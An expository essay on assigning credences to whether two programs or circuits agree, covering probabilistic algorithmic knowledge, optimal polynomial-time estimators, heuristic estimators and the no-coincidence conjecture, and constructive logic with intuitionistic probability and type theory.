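The number 0.00002 is the probability of a match given that the polynomials differ. The engineer wants the probability that they differ given a match, which requires a prior. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, work out how much one can say without a prior.

They call a randomised algorithm (α, β)-reliable for a claim if it answers "yes" with probability at least α when the claim is true and at most β when it is false. The one-point test of polynomials is (1, 0.00002)-reliable for agreement everywhere. The weight of evidence that an answer gives to the claim is

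(probability of the answer if the claim is true) / (that probability + probability of the answer if the claim is false).

For example, suppose a coin is either double-headed or fair, and a toss comes up heads. The weight for "double-headed" is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how common double-headed coins are. A "yes" from an (α, β)-reliable algorithm has a weight of at least α/(α + β), which is about 0.99998 for the polynomial test.

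The weight equals the new credence only when the prior is 1/2. A weight w turns a prior p into wp / (wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)). Suppose the engineer picked B at random from a million candidate formulas, only one of which is right. Her prior is one in a million, and the bound allows about twenty wrong candidates to pass the test. After a pass, she can be sure only that her credence should be at least about 0.05. Passing at a second random point would raise that lower bound to more than 0.999.

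Halpern and Pucella suggest that someone without a prior can work backwards from the weight of the evidence to the prior she would need to reach a given credence. For example, a "yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm gives a credence of at least 0.9 to anyone whose prior was at least 0.01. Replacing A with B in the earlier decision was worthwhile at a credence above 10/11, and one successful polynomial test is enough to reach that for anyone whose prior was above about 0.0002.

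Logical omniscience is a problem here too. Halpern and Pucella discuss Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, in which at least half of the possible random choices expose a composite number. In the usual models of knowledge, someone who can see the number considers only worlds in which arithmetic holds, so she already knows whether it is prime and the test adds nothing. Halpern and Pucella therefore let her consider "impossible possible worlds", a term from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, in which a number that is actually prime is composite. With those worlds in the model, a "yes" from the test is evidence that the number is prime, with a weight of at least 2/3, as one would expect.

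### The best estimate that an efficient program can make

If the weight of evidence doesn't determine the prior, the prior has to come from somewhere else. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, derives credences from the distribution a question is drawn from and the time available to answer it. In Kosoy's example, a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that a passing car's licence number, 7,614,829, is composite. About one number in 16 of that size is prime, but this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability that it is prime to more than a fifth. At those odds it is worth betting that the number is prime, although it is in fact 271 × 28,099.

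For circuits, let Dₖ be a probability distribution over pairs of size k, such as the pairs that the engineer's design software produces. Let f be 1 for a pair that agrees everywhere and 0 for any other pair. An estimator P is a program that reads the pair and returns a number within a time polynomial in k. Its error is the average of (P − f)² over pairs from Dₖ. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every rival Q that also runs in polynomial time,

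error of P ≤ error of Q + ε(k),

where ε is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other power of this kind.

A bettor minimises her expected squared error by reporting her actual credence. The bettor on π with credence 0.73 would have minimised her expected rate of incoherence by claiming to be certain, but her expected squared error is about 0.20 if she announces 0.73 and 0.27 if she announces 1.

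Suppose that 30% of the software's pairs agree everywhere. An estimator that always returns 0.3 has an error of 0.21. Suppose also that A and B have the same number of AND gates in half of the pairs, and that 55% of those pairs agree everywhere, compared with 5% of the rest. An estimator that returns 0.55 when the gate counts match and 0.05 when they don't has an error of only about 0.15, so always returning 0.3 isn't optimal.

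A closely related definition requires that no efficient test can detect a pattern in the estimator's errors. For every polynomial-time program S, the average of (P − f) × S must be negligible. To see the connection, suppose that the average is some number c that isn't negligible, and that S takes values between −1 and 1. Then P − cS is a better estimator, because its error differs from that of P by

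−2c² + c² × (average of S²) ≤ −c².

In the example, let S be 1 for pairs with equal numbers of AND gates and 0 for the rest. Then c is −0.125. The correction raises the estimate for pairs where S is 1 from 0.3 to 0.425, and the error falls from 0.21 to about 0.19. An estimator that meets the condition can't be improved by such corrections. Logical inductors meet a similar standard, with traders in place of tests, but their guarantees apply to one sequence of prices rather than an average over a distribution.

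Kosoy proves that these estimators behave much like probabilities. Under certain conditions they are calibrated. They can be added for mutually exclusive events and multiplied for events that are independent in a suitable computational sense, and the ratio of two of them can serve as a conditional probability. The average difference between two optimal estimators for the same problem tends to 0. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator for some questions with definite answers.

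Some conditional estimates make sense even when the condition is false. The engineer can ask how probable it is that A and B agree given that B never returns 1, although B returns 1 on some input she hasn't found. A false mathematical statement implies anything, but Kosoy shows that the answer is still fixed, up to a small average difference, when it is hard enough to tell that the condition is false.

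Two general existence theorems use a specially chosen meaning of "negligible", under which polynomially more resources can reduce the error only negligibly. The first theorem covers every distribution and question, but its estimator needs an advice string, a short text supplied for each size. The advice is the best short program for that size, and there may be no way to compute it.

The second theorem applies when one can efficiently generate sample questions together with answers that are right on average. The engineer may be able to do this by taking a random circuit and either rewriting it with rules that preserve its behaviour, to get a pair that agrees, or inserting a fault that changes the output on a known input, to get a pair that differs. The estimator then generates many such pairs, runs every short program on them for a limited time, picks the program with the smallest squared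 error, and runs it on the real pair. The estimator needs no advice if the sampler needs none.

This gives her a good credence only if her own pair resembles the ones she generated. The guarantee covers the average over the distribution as k grows, so an optimal estimator may be badly wrong about any single pair. An optimal estimator also doesn't always exist. If there is just one question for each size, like the compiler's one pair a day, a rival estimator could have the answer for a given size built in. Kosoy uses this to show that, without longer advice, an optimal estimator for such questions must be almost perfect, so none exists if the questions are too hard to estimate that well.

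### Independent until someone finds a connection

Random tests use only a circuit's inputs and outputs, and the estimators above learn from other pairs of circuits. One can also read the circuit and work out what it should do. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study a rule for doing this that mathematicians often use informally. Someone who has estimates for the averages of two quantities X and Y, but knows nothing about how they are related, estimates the average of XY by multiplying them. If she later notices a connection, she corrects the estimate.

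Here are two small circuits with shared inputs, which reproduce the numbers in an example by Christiano and colleagues:

A = (z₁ OR z₂) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)

B = (z₂ OR z₃) AND (z₁ XOR z₃)

The three inputs are random bits. We first treat the inputs of every gate as independent. The OR gates return 1 with probability 3/4 and the XOR gate with probability 1/2, so A and B each return 1 with probability 3/8. Under this assumption, their outputs match with probability 3/8 × 3/8 + 5/8 × 5/8 = 34/64, or about 0.53.

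Both circuits contain the gate z₁ XOR z₃. When it returns 0, both circuits return 0. When it returns 1, they differ only if exactly one OR gate returns 1, which has probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 if the OR gates are independent. The estimated probability of a match therefore rises to 1 − 1/2 × 3/8, or about 0.81.

But the OR gates also share the input z₂. If z₂ is 1, both return 1. If z₂ is 0, they return z₁ and z₃, which differ with probability 1/2 by default. A disagreement now needs three events with probability 1/2 each, so the estimated probability of a match rises again, to 7/8.

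Finally, the XOR gate returns 1 only when z₁ and z₃ differ. So if it returns 1 and z₂ is 0, the circuits certainly disagree. The estimate drops to 3/4. This is correct because A and B differ on two of the eight inputs.

| Connection noticed | Estimated probability of a match |
|---|---|
| none | 0.53 |
| both circuits use z₁ XOR z₃ | 0.81 |
| both OR gates use z₂ | 0.88 |
| z₁ and z₃ differ when the XOR gate returns 1 | 0.75 |

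Each argument is valid, but the one about z₂ moves the estimate from 0.81 to 0.88, further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any estimator to avoid this. So a person who chooses which valid arguments to present can usually mislead the listener.

The rule can also give a credence where random tests are useless. Let A be SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data that returns 256 bits, and let B always return 256 zeros. Do they match on any 256-bit input? If every gate's inputs are independent, each output bit of A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A and B match on a given input with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If matches on the 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs are also independent of each other, the probability of at least one match is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. A billion random tests would almost certainly find no match whether or not one exists.

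### How far to trust a heuristic argument

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such a number may mislead: chance, which is already factored into the number, and the possibility that someone may find a connection that changes the estimate completely, which is not.

For example, let one program return a³ + b³ and another return c³, for positive whole numbers a, b and c. If we assume that perfect cubes and sums of two cubes are independent, the expected number of matches grows without limit, though very slowly, so the programs match somewhere with probability 1. But a formula turns any match into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large match comes from smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small matches, there are none at all, and the credence that the programs match somewhere falls from 1 to 0.

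The same heuristic argument correctly predicts that a similar equation, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, spread very thinly. Leonhard Euler had conjectured in 1769 that it has none. Noam Elkies found the first solution in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

To make this kind of reasoning precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They would like it to have six properties:

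- its estimate of a constant is that constant;
- its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates;
- a proof that a quantity isn't negative can keep the estimate from being negative;
- irrelevant arguments change nothing;
- the order and repetition of arguments change nothing;
- it multiplies its estimates for two quantities when no argument connects them.

They know of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt tracks the correlations identified in the arguments, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. So the method worked on the two small circuits partly because a person could see which connections mattered and how to combine them.

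In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman looks for estimators whose estimates add up correctly and respect proofs, using Boolean circuits as the test case. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates 0.5 and also expects that estimate to be 0.1 too low, it should have returned 0.6.

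Christiano and colleagues argue that earlier theories of logical uncertainty don't fill this gap. A logical inductor wouldn't immediately change its credence when given a good heuristic argument, though it would learn to rely on such arguments if they kept predicting well. Random sampling doesn't fill the gap either. It can show that C usually returns 0 but not why, because it gives the same results for a circuit and for a scrambled version that nobody can understand.

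### Coincidences that need a reason

The presumption of independence has trouble with circuits that agree on every input. If A and B match on each input with an independent probability of 1/2, they agree on all 2⁶⁴ inputs with probability 1 in 2 to the power 2⁶⁴. In practice, this is the same as the coin-toss prior's credence of 0. Yet engineers routinely replace circuits with equivalent ones. Such pairs agree for a reason, and a good estimator would change its credence when given that reason. Does every such agreement have a reason that someone could point out?

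The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a restricted version of this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate, and therefore the whole circuit, sends different inputs to different outputs.

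1. Let R be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros.
2. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If R behaved like a random rearrangement, each would lead to such an output with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability that none does is about e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10 this is already less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.
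3. The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier, a program that takes R and a short text. For every R with the coincidence, some text makes the verifier accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no text does.

The text represents the reason. An earlier version was closer to the engineer's problem, because it concerned circuits that return 1 on every input. It failed because many random circuits with enough layers return the same bit on every input, which leaves no coincidence to explain. Also, a verifier could do well without any text by running the circuit on a few random inputs. The coincidence in the newer version is hard to check by sampling, because a random input that ends in n zeros breaks the pattern only with probability 1/2ⁿ.

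If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the coincidence, not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every pair of equivalent circuits would then have a short proof of equivalence, which most complexity theorists doubt. Because the actual conjecture is weaker, the verifier can accept evidence much weaker than a proof. For example, if R leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern, the same calculation gives the coincidence a probability of about 1/e, or 0.37. The verifier has to accept this structure as a possible reason for the coincidence, even though most circuits with this structure don't have the coincidence.

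The evidence for the conjecture is mostly intuition. The Alignment Research Center hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks in this way, and it might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. It also expects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle it. A forum post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that under a further assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, which gives a sceptic more claims to try to refute. In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, a sceptic suggests that the principle holds for systems with a compressible structure but not in general. The sceptic wrote two precise versions of the principle to gather evidence, but later added that these "don't count".

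Even if the principle is true, the engineer should be careful about inferring from a billion matches that the circuits always agree. That many matches would be extremely unlikely if the circuits were unrelated, so there must be a reason for them. The reason could be that someone made B by copying A and changing the copy's output on one secret input.

### Estimates that beat sampling

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has worked on a more measurable goal, which its *ARC progress update* describes as outperforming random sampling. Its guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. As the talk *Low probability estimation* presents it, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the underlying structure should be able to do at least as well. *mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on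 several random problems. One of these problems is estimating how many inputs make a random logical formula true, which is close to estimating how often C returns 1.

The most detailed results concern neural networks, which are circuits on real numbers. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such a network over random inputs without running it on any input. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution at each layer in turn by tracking its cumulants. The first cumulants of a distribution are its averages, the second are its variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far it departs from a normal distribution. Tracking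 cumulants is a systematic version of the corrections for shared inputs in the two small circuits.

It works here because most correlations are small. In a layer of n numbers, the covariance of two different numbers is typically about 1/√n, so the error from ignoring higher-order connections shrinks as the network gets wider. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues prove this for random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between them, if ε² is at most about 1/n². In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, their algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rare events, which seldom appear in samples.

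They also applied the method to a pair of networks, training one to imitate another of a different width. In place of sample runs, they used an analytic estimate of the difference between the two. This measures agreement from the weights alone, but the imitated network had random weights, which lack the strong, deliberate correlations that a designed or trained circuit may contain. The estimate is also an average over inputs, so a difference on a single input out of 2⁶⁴ would hardly change it.

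## When agreement must be proved: credences in constructive logic

This example again uses the two programs built from Goldbach's conjecture. For each whole number n ≥ 1, A returns 1 if 2n + 2 is the sum of two primes and 0 if it isn't, and B always returns 1. A referee has to state how confident she is that they agree on every input. She accepts "A and B agree everywhere" only if she has a proof, and "they do not" only if she has a refutation. So far she has neither. She has credence 0.6 in the first sentence and 0.1 in the second, and leaves the remaining 0.3 uncommitted.

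Coherent credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so by that standard the referee has made a mistake. A bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 70 cents and wait to collect a dollar. She replies that he may wait forever, because a ticket pays only if someone settles the question. She can use constructive logic to defend this reply.

### Proofs as programs

Constructive logic explains "and", "or" and the other connectives by what counts as a proof:

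| Sentence | What proves it | Matching type of data |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | a proof of φ and a proof of ψ | pairs |
| φ or ψ | a proof of one of them, with a label for which one | labelled values |
| φ implies ψ | a method that turns any proof of φ into a proof of ψ | functions |
| not φ | a method that turns any proof of φ into a contradiction | functions into the empty type |
| for every x, φ(x) | one method that returns a proof of φ(x) for any given x | functions whose result type depends on x |
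| there is an x with φ(x) | a particular x and a proof of φ(x) | pairs whose second type depends on the first part |

Let E be the sentence that A and B agree on every input. The referee can't assert "E or not E" without a proof of E or a proof of not E. A general proof that any two programs that always halt either agree on every input or don't would give a method for deciding which is true of each pair, and Rice showed that no such method exists.

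The referee can't deny "E or not E" either. Suppose someone refuted it. A proof of E would also prove "E or not E", contradicting the refutation, so "not E" would be provable. But "not E" also proves "E or not E", so the refutation leads to a contradiction. Her credence in "neither E nor not E" is therefore 0, and her uncommitted 0.3 isn't credence in a third possibility.

The last column of the table gives the Curry–Howard correspondence. A type is a class of data, such as numbers or pairs of numbers. Each proposition corresponds to a type, and its proofs are the programs of that type. For example, the program that swaps the two parts of a pair proves that "φ and ψ" implies "ψ and φ". The proof by induction that a loop and the formula n(n + 1)/2 give the same sums is a recursive program. On input 0, it returns a proof that the loop and the formula agree on 0. On input n + 1, it calls itself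 on n and adds a line of algebra.

The language usually used for such proofs is the type theory of the logician Per Martin-Löf, in which a type can mention a number, so that "A(n) = B(n)" is a different type for each n. (Quantifying over propositions themselves is a further step, which the language System F allows.)

In this setting, "proof" can mean either a verification or a formal proof. Sterling (2015) argues in *Type theory and its meaning explanations* that verification is the central notion if one takes Martin-Löf's explanations of meaning as definitive. If two numbers are equal, a fixed token is enough to verify that they are. A program that returns this token on every input therefore verifies E if Goldbach's conjecture is true, whether or not anyone can tell that it does. But the referee has to be able to recognise that what she accepts is a proof, so she needs a formal proof, which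 a machine can check.

Heyting arithmetic has the axioms of Peano arithmetic but uses constructive logic. The two theories prove exactly the same Π⁰₂ sentences, so with these axioms, her insistence on constructive proof does not change which pairs of programs she can prove agree everywhere.

### Credences that need not add up to 1

Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, states axioms for credences that work with any background logic:

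- P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction;
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a theorem;
- P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) if ψ follows from φ;
- P(φ) + P(ψ) = P(φ or ψ) + P(φ and ψ).

With classical logic, these are equivalent to the usual axioms. With constructive logic, also called intuitionistic logic, they define what Weatherson calls intuitionistic probability. Putting E and "not E" into the last axiom gives

P(E) + P(not E) = P(E or not E) + P(E and not E) = P(E or not E) + 0.

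In classical logic, "E or not E" is a theorem, so the credences in E and in not E sum to 1. In constructive logic, the axioms require only that the sum be at most 1, and the referee's credence in "E or not E" is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

The last axiom is stronger than the usual rule, which lets one add credences only when two sentences exclude each other. Weatherson shows that constructive logic needs the stronger form. Let p and q be two unrelated sentences. Suppose someone gives credence 1 to "p or q" and to everything that follows from it, and 0 to every other sentence, including p and q. These credences satisfy the other three axioms and the usual rule. But someone who is certain of "p or q" should have some credence in p or in q, and only the stronger axiom requires it.

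The referee's credences can be represented on a tree of states of knowledge, a device due to the logician Saul Kripke. At the root, E is still open. One branch leads to a state where someone has proved E, and another to a state where someone has refuted it. Suppose these three states have weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the referee's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the states that establish it. If a friend tells her that someone has settled the question, but not which way, her credence in E rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

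Weatherson is mainly interested in people who have no evidence at all. Such a person may want to give low credence to both a sentence and its negation. Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, among others, allows this but still gives "φ or not φ" credence 1, so it has to drop the rule that the credences in φ and not φ add up to the credence in "φ or not φ". Weatherson keeps that rule and instead allows the credence in "φ or not φ" to be below 1.

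### Tickets that pay only when someone finds out

Weatherson defends his axioms with a betting argument. It starts from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation that a bettor collects when people discover that the event has happened, not when it happens.

Let a ticket on φ pay $1 once φ is known, and let a ticket on "φ or ψ" pay only when a ticket on φ or a ticket on ψ would. Suppose that the bettor values a list of tickets at the sum of her credences in them. Weatherson calls her coherent if she never values one list above another that is guaranteed to pay at least as much. He proves that she is coherent in this sense exactly when her credences obey his axioms for constructive logic:

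1. Suppose that she violates the addition axiom for φ and ψ. Compare tickets on φ and on ψ with tickets on "φ or ψ" and on "φ and ψ". In every state of knowledge, both lists pay the same amount, which is $0, $1 or $2. But she values them differently, so she is incoherent. Similar comparisons deal with the other axioms.
2. Now suppose that she obeys the axioms. For any list of k tickets, repeated use of the addition axiom shows that her credences in the k sentences add up to the same total as her credences in "at least one of them is true", "at least two are true", and so on up to k.
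3. If one list always pays at least as much as another, each "at least" sentence for the second list implies the matching sentence for the first. She therefore values the first list at least as highly.

The bookmaker who bought both tickets from the referee for 70 cents gains 30 cents if anyone settles the question and loses 70 cents if nobody does. The referee doesn't face a sure loss, so the usual Dutch book against her fails.

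Weatherson admits that adding up the values of tickets in this way is unrealistic and "economically suspect". He also assumes that bettors are logically proficient, so that when a ticket on φ wins, so does a ticket on anything that follows constructively from φ. This assumption is still a form of logical omniscience, though for a logic weaker than classical logic.

The referee's prices also may not measure her credence in E. A bettor who accepts classical logic could post the same prices if she thought it 60% probable that someone would prove E, 10% that someone would refute it, and 30% that nobody would do either. "Someone will prove E" and "someone will refute E" aren't negations of each other, so their probabilities can add up to less than 1 even in classical logic. The weights on the tree are an ordinary probability distribution.

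For the Goldbach programs, we can work out this bettor's credence in E. If the programs disagree on some input, checking inputs one after another will eventually find it. So if she expects people to keep checking forever, the question can stay open forever only if the programs agree. Her whole 30% is therefore credence that the programs agree but nobody ever proves it, and her credence in E is 0.9. She and the referee would trade the same tickets at the same prices, so we can't use the betting argument to tell which of them has the right credence.

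Harman thought constructive logic would be the wrong result, so he rejected the project of explaining the meaning of sentences through probability. Weatherson adopts Harman's observation without drawing that conclusion.

### Why a single input leaves no gap

Suppose the referee asks only whether the two programs for π return the same digit at position 10³⁰. Constructive logic proves that any two natural numbers are either equal or not equal. The proof is a program that subtracts 1 from both numbers until at least one reaches 0, then checks whether the other is also 0. Both π programs halt, so one can run them and apply this test to their outputs. "A(x) = B(x) or not" is therefore a theorem. Its credence is 1, and by the addition axiom the credences in A(x) = B(x) and its negation add to 1.

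The same holds for "A and B agree on the first trillion inputs", since a loop can check the inputs one after another. For programs that always halt, the gap appears only for agreement on every input, where the loop might never finish. If a program may run forever, there can be a gap even for a single input.

Allowing two credences to add up to less than 1 is not nearly enough to help the bettor on π. We can write out a finished run in Heyting arithmetic just as in Peano arithmetic, so Heyting arithmetic proves or refutes A(x) = B(x). If Heyting arithmetic is the background theory, Weatherson's axioms give the sentence credence 1 or 0, as classical coherence did.

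The weaker axioms also limit the referee's credence in E. If the Goldbach programs disagree on some input, Heyting arithmetic refutes E, and her credence in it has to be 0. She may therefore hold a credence of 0.6 only if E is true. The weaker axioms don't make credences computable either. The argument with program D applies to Heyting arithmetic unchanged, because it used only the requirements that theorems get credence 1 and refutable sentences get credence 0.

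### Credences about proofs themselves

In 2014, Eli Sennesh proposed attaching credences to statements of the form "a proves φ", where a is a program and φ is its type. He presented the idea at a Tel Aviv workshop, announced in *Meetup : MIRIx Tel-Aviv* (2014), on probabilities over sentences in expressive logics, for use in a decision theory. Sennesh called himself a "computational trinitarian". nLab's *logic over dependent type theory* explains this view as combining propositions as types and programs as proofs with the relation between type theory and category theory, a general mathematics of structure.

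His proposal has four rules:

- Anything the reasoner has assumed as a hypothesis gets credence 1.
- The credence in "a proves φ", given that b proves ψ, is the credence in "a proves φ" after adding ψ to the hypotheses. A variable x then replaces every proof of ψ inside a.
- The credence that a and b together prove "φ and ψ" is the credence that b proves ψ, times the credence that a proves φ given that b proves ψ.
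- If x stands for a proof of φ that nobody has found or assumed, the credence that x proves φ is the Solomonoff weight of φ. In the spirit of Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, each program of k bits has weight 2⁻ᵏ, and one adds up the weights of all the programs that prove φ.

Suppose a mathematician has proved E from a lemma that she can't yet prove. Her proof is a program with a variable where the proof of the lemma should be. Given the lemma, her credence that the program proves E is 1, so her credence that the lemma and E both hold is the Solomonoff weight of the lemma.

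Sennesh had no rule for "or", though he expected to find one in the literature on the λμ-calculus. The λ-calculus is a minimal language of functions, and its typed programs correspond to constructive proofs. The λμ-calculus adds an instruction for jumping back to an earlier point in a run, which is enough to prove "φ or not φ". The program that proves it first returns "not φ". If it later receives a proof of φ, it jumps back and returns "φ" with that proof.

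He moved to this classical calculus to keep the classical axioms of probability. He thought a reasoner using constructive logic could believe only what it could prove by computation. Benjamin Fox, another participant, had also pointed out that constructive logic would make it no easier for an agent to trust its own reasoning.

But the Solomonoff weights don't fit the classical axioms. A theorem whose shortest proof is very long gets a tiny weight, and its negation gets 0 if the theory is consistent, so the two add up to far less than 1. "Programs C and Z agree on every input" is equivalent to the consistency of Peano arithmetic and has neither a proof nor a refutation in that arithmetic, so if only complete proofs count, it and its negation both get 0. The weight measures how easily a random search would find a proof, not how probable the sentence is.

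In the discussion of the proposal, one critic asked why anyone should trust a proposition with the value 0.9999999, other than because someone had called the value a probability. Sennesh answered that the value is the degree of belief in a proposition that is justified by a proof from premises with their own probabilities. The value therefore depends on the probabilities of the premises.

### A digit that nobody has evaluated yet

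Another critic raised Savage's difficulty with π. A person can take arithmetic and the definition of π as given and still be extremely uncertain about its 31,415,926th digit. But if the axioms have credence 1, the rules of probability give each possible digit a credence of either 0 or 1. The critic concluded that credences must follow different rules from probabilities if they are to allow for ignorance about the digit.

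Sennesh replied that this kind of uncertainty is about terms, not sentences. Before anyone runs it, A(x) is an unevaluated term of type "digit". The reasoner knows that it has some value of that type, so she can spread her credence evenly over the ten digits. If the output has several layers, like a list of lists, evaluation reveals the outermost layer first and then the parts inside it. Her distribution narrows as the evaluation goes on, and she gives credence 1 to a single value only once the term is fully evaluated.

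This describes the bettor's situation well, but it doesn't determine her credence that the two programs agree. If one treats separate terms as independent, the answer depends on how one represents the outputs:

| Unevaluated terms | Even spread over | Credence in A(x) = B(x) |
|---|---|---|
| one term that compares A(x) with B(x) | yes and no | 1/2 |
| A(x) and B(x), as digits | ten values each | 1/10 |
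| A(x) and B(x), as numbers built up from 0 | "it is 0" and "it is one more than another number", at every step | 1/3 |

In the last row, each program returns 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on, so the probability of a match is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. Sennesh's reply gives no reason to prefer one representation over another. It also gives the bettor no way to raise her credence when she notices that both formulas equal π, unless she proves it without using the distributions.

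The reply doesn't extend to agreement on every input. A program that just checks every input can never finish with a "yes", so there may be no term whose evaluation would answer the question. The bettor knew that A(x) had a value, but the referee doesn't know whether E has a proof. Sennesh accepted that sentences the axioms leave undecided may be harder to handle.

He did suggest that learning a universal sentence from its instances is so hard because, on the constructive reading, the learner has to search for a single program that proves every instance. He thought this explains why no computable approximation can satisfy the Gaifman condition. But that condition concerns only the credences in the instances, and it would give credence 1 to agreement everywhere even if no such program existed.

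### Evidence as a kind of data

In *Logic of Probability and Conjecture*, Crane also uses constructive logic, but without numerical probabilities. He adds a type Prob(φ) to Martin-Löf's type theory for each proposition φ. The members of this type are pieces of evidence for φ, and to conjecture φ is to have one. The main rules are that every proof of φ provides evidence for φ, that a proof of "φ implies ψ" turns evidence for φ into evidence for ψ, and that there is no evidence for a contradiction.

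Crane wants a logic for mathematicians' conjectures. Someone who conjectures φ and has proved that φ implies ψ will normally conjecture ψ too, and his rules justify this step. Evidence for "φ or ψ" need not be evidence for either one. Evidence for φ may also be incompatible with evidence for ψ, so the two need not combine into evidence for both. Crane knew of no earlier type-theoretic account of probability, but *A Type Theory for Probabilistic and Bayesian Reasoning* (2015) had introduced one, with a quantitative logic and rules for calculating conditional probabilities.

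Crane's basic rules don't allow comparisons of strength, so the referee can't use them to say that she finds agreement more probable than disagreement. He suggests adding an ordering of evidence, or treating evidence that there is evidence for φ as a weaker grade of evidence for φ.

A more serious problem comes from the rule that there is no evidence for a contradiction. Crane derives from it that evidence for φ, together with a proof of "φ or not φ", yields a proof of φ. For two halting programs and one input, the derivation runs as follows:

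1. Run both programs. The result is either a proof that A(x) = B(x) or a refutation.
2. Suppose that it is a refutation. This is a function that turns any proof of A(x) = B(x) into a contradiction, so it also turns evidence for A(x) = B(x) into evidence for a contradiction. There is no such evidence.
3. The result is therefore a proof that A(x) = B(x).

Crane says this seems counterintuitive only at first, because anyone who has a constructive proof of "φ or not φ" already has a proof of one or the other. But it means evidence about a single input can never mislead. If the bettor's half-remembered formula for π had been wrong, and the programs had returned different digits, her memory would not have counted as evidence that they agreed.

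If two programs provably always halt, any evidence that they agree on every input also yields a proof that they do. Crane shows that evidence for a universal sentence gives evidence for each of its instances. The three steps above turn this evidence into a proof of each instance, using one method that works for every input. Constructive logic counts such a method as a proof of the universal sentence. Any evidence that the Goldbach programs agree everywhere would therefore yield a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

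Crane's example of evidence is that every even number from 6 to 200 is the sum of two odd primes. If that check were a member of Prob(φ), where φ is Goldbach's conjecture, his rules would turn it into a proof of the conjecture. Someone who adds the check to the theory as evidence has in effect assumed the conjecture. To allow evidence that can mislead, Crane would have to weaken either the rule about contradictions or the rule that carries evidence from a proposition to its consequences.

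## Quantifying over propositions: why second-order constructive logic is harder

The referee's sentence E, that the two Goldbach programs agree on every input, quantifies only over numbers. Leibniz suggested another way to express equality, by saying that two things have every property in common. That sentence quantifies over properties, so it is second-order. The simplest second-order logic leaves out the things that have the properties and quantifies only over propositions. Its constructive version corresponds to a programming language, System F.

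Suppose that the referee rewrites both programs in System F and now wants a credence that A and B have every property in common.

### Programs that take types as inputs

The logician Jean-Yves Girard introduced System F in 1971 to settle a conjecture about proofs in second-order logic, according to *Polymorphism and the obstinate circularity of second order logic* (2017). The computer scientist John Reynolds later found the same language independently. A type in System F is a variable X, a function type S → T, or a type ∀X T, in which X ranges over all types.

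Besides ordinary functions, the language has programs that take a type as input. One takes any type X, then a value x of type X, and returns x. Its type is ∀X (X → X). By the Curry–Howard correspondence, this program is also a proof that every proposition implies itself.

Numbers are also programs of this kind. The number 3 takes a type X, a function from X to X and a starting value, and applies the function three times, so a number works as a loop of fixed length. System F has no instruction for looping until a condition is met, and Girard proved that all its programs halt. It can still compute anything that needs only loops whose length is fixed before they start, such as A's search through the pairs of numbers that add up to 2n + 2, and much more.

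### Falsity, "or" and equality

System F has no separate symbols for falsity, "or" and "and", because → and ∀ are enough to define them. Zdanowski (2016), in *Second order intuitionistic propositional logic of the real line is decidable*, lists the definitions, and the one for equality is Leibniz's:

- falsity is ∀X X;
- "φ or ψ" is ∀X ((φ → X) → ((ψ → X) → X));
- "φ and ψ" is ∀X ((φ → (ψ → X)) → X);
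- a = b is ∀Q (Q(a) → Q(b)), where Q ranges over properties.

Falsity is the claim that every proposition is true. "φ or ψ" means that every proposition that follows from φ and also from ψ is true. The definition of equality goes slightly beyond System F, whose types can't mention particular programs. The definition belongs to second-order predicate logic, which also has quantifiers over properties.

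The definition of equality works in both directions, although it looks one-sided. Suppose that a = b, and let R(x) be the property "Q(x) → Q(a)". Then R(a) is trivially true, so R(b), which is Q(b) → Q(a), is also true.

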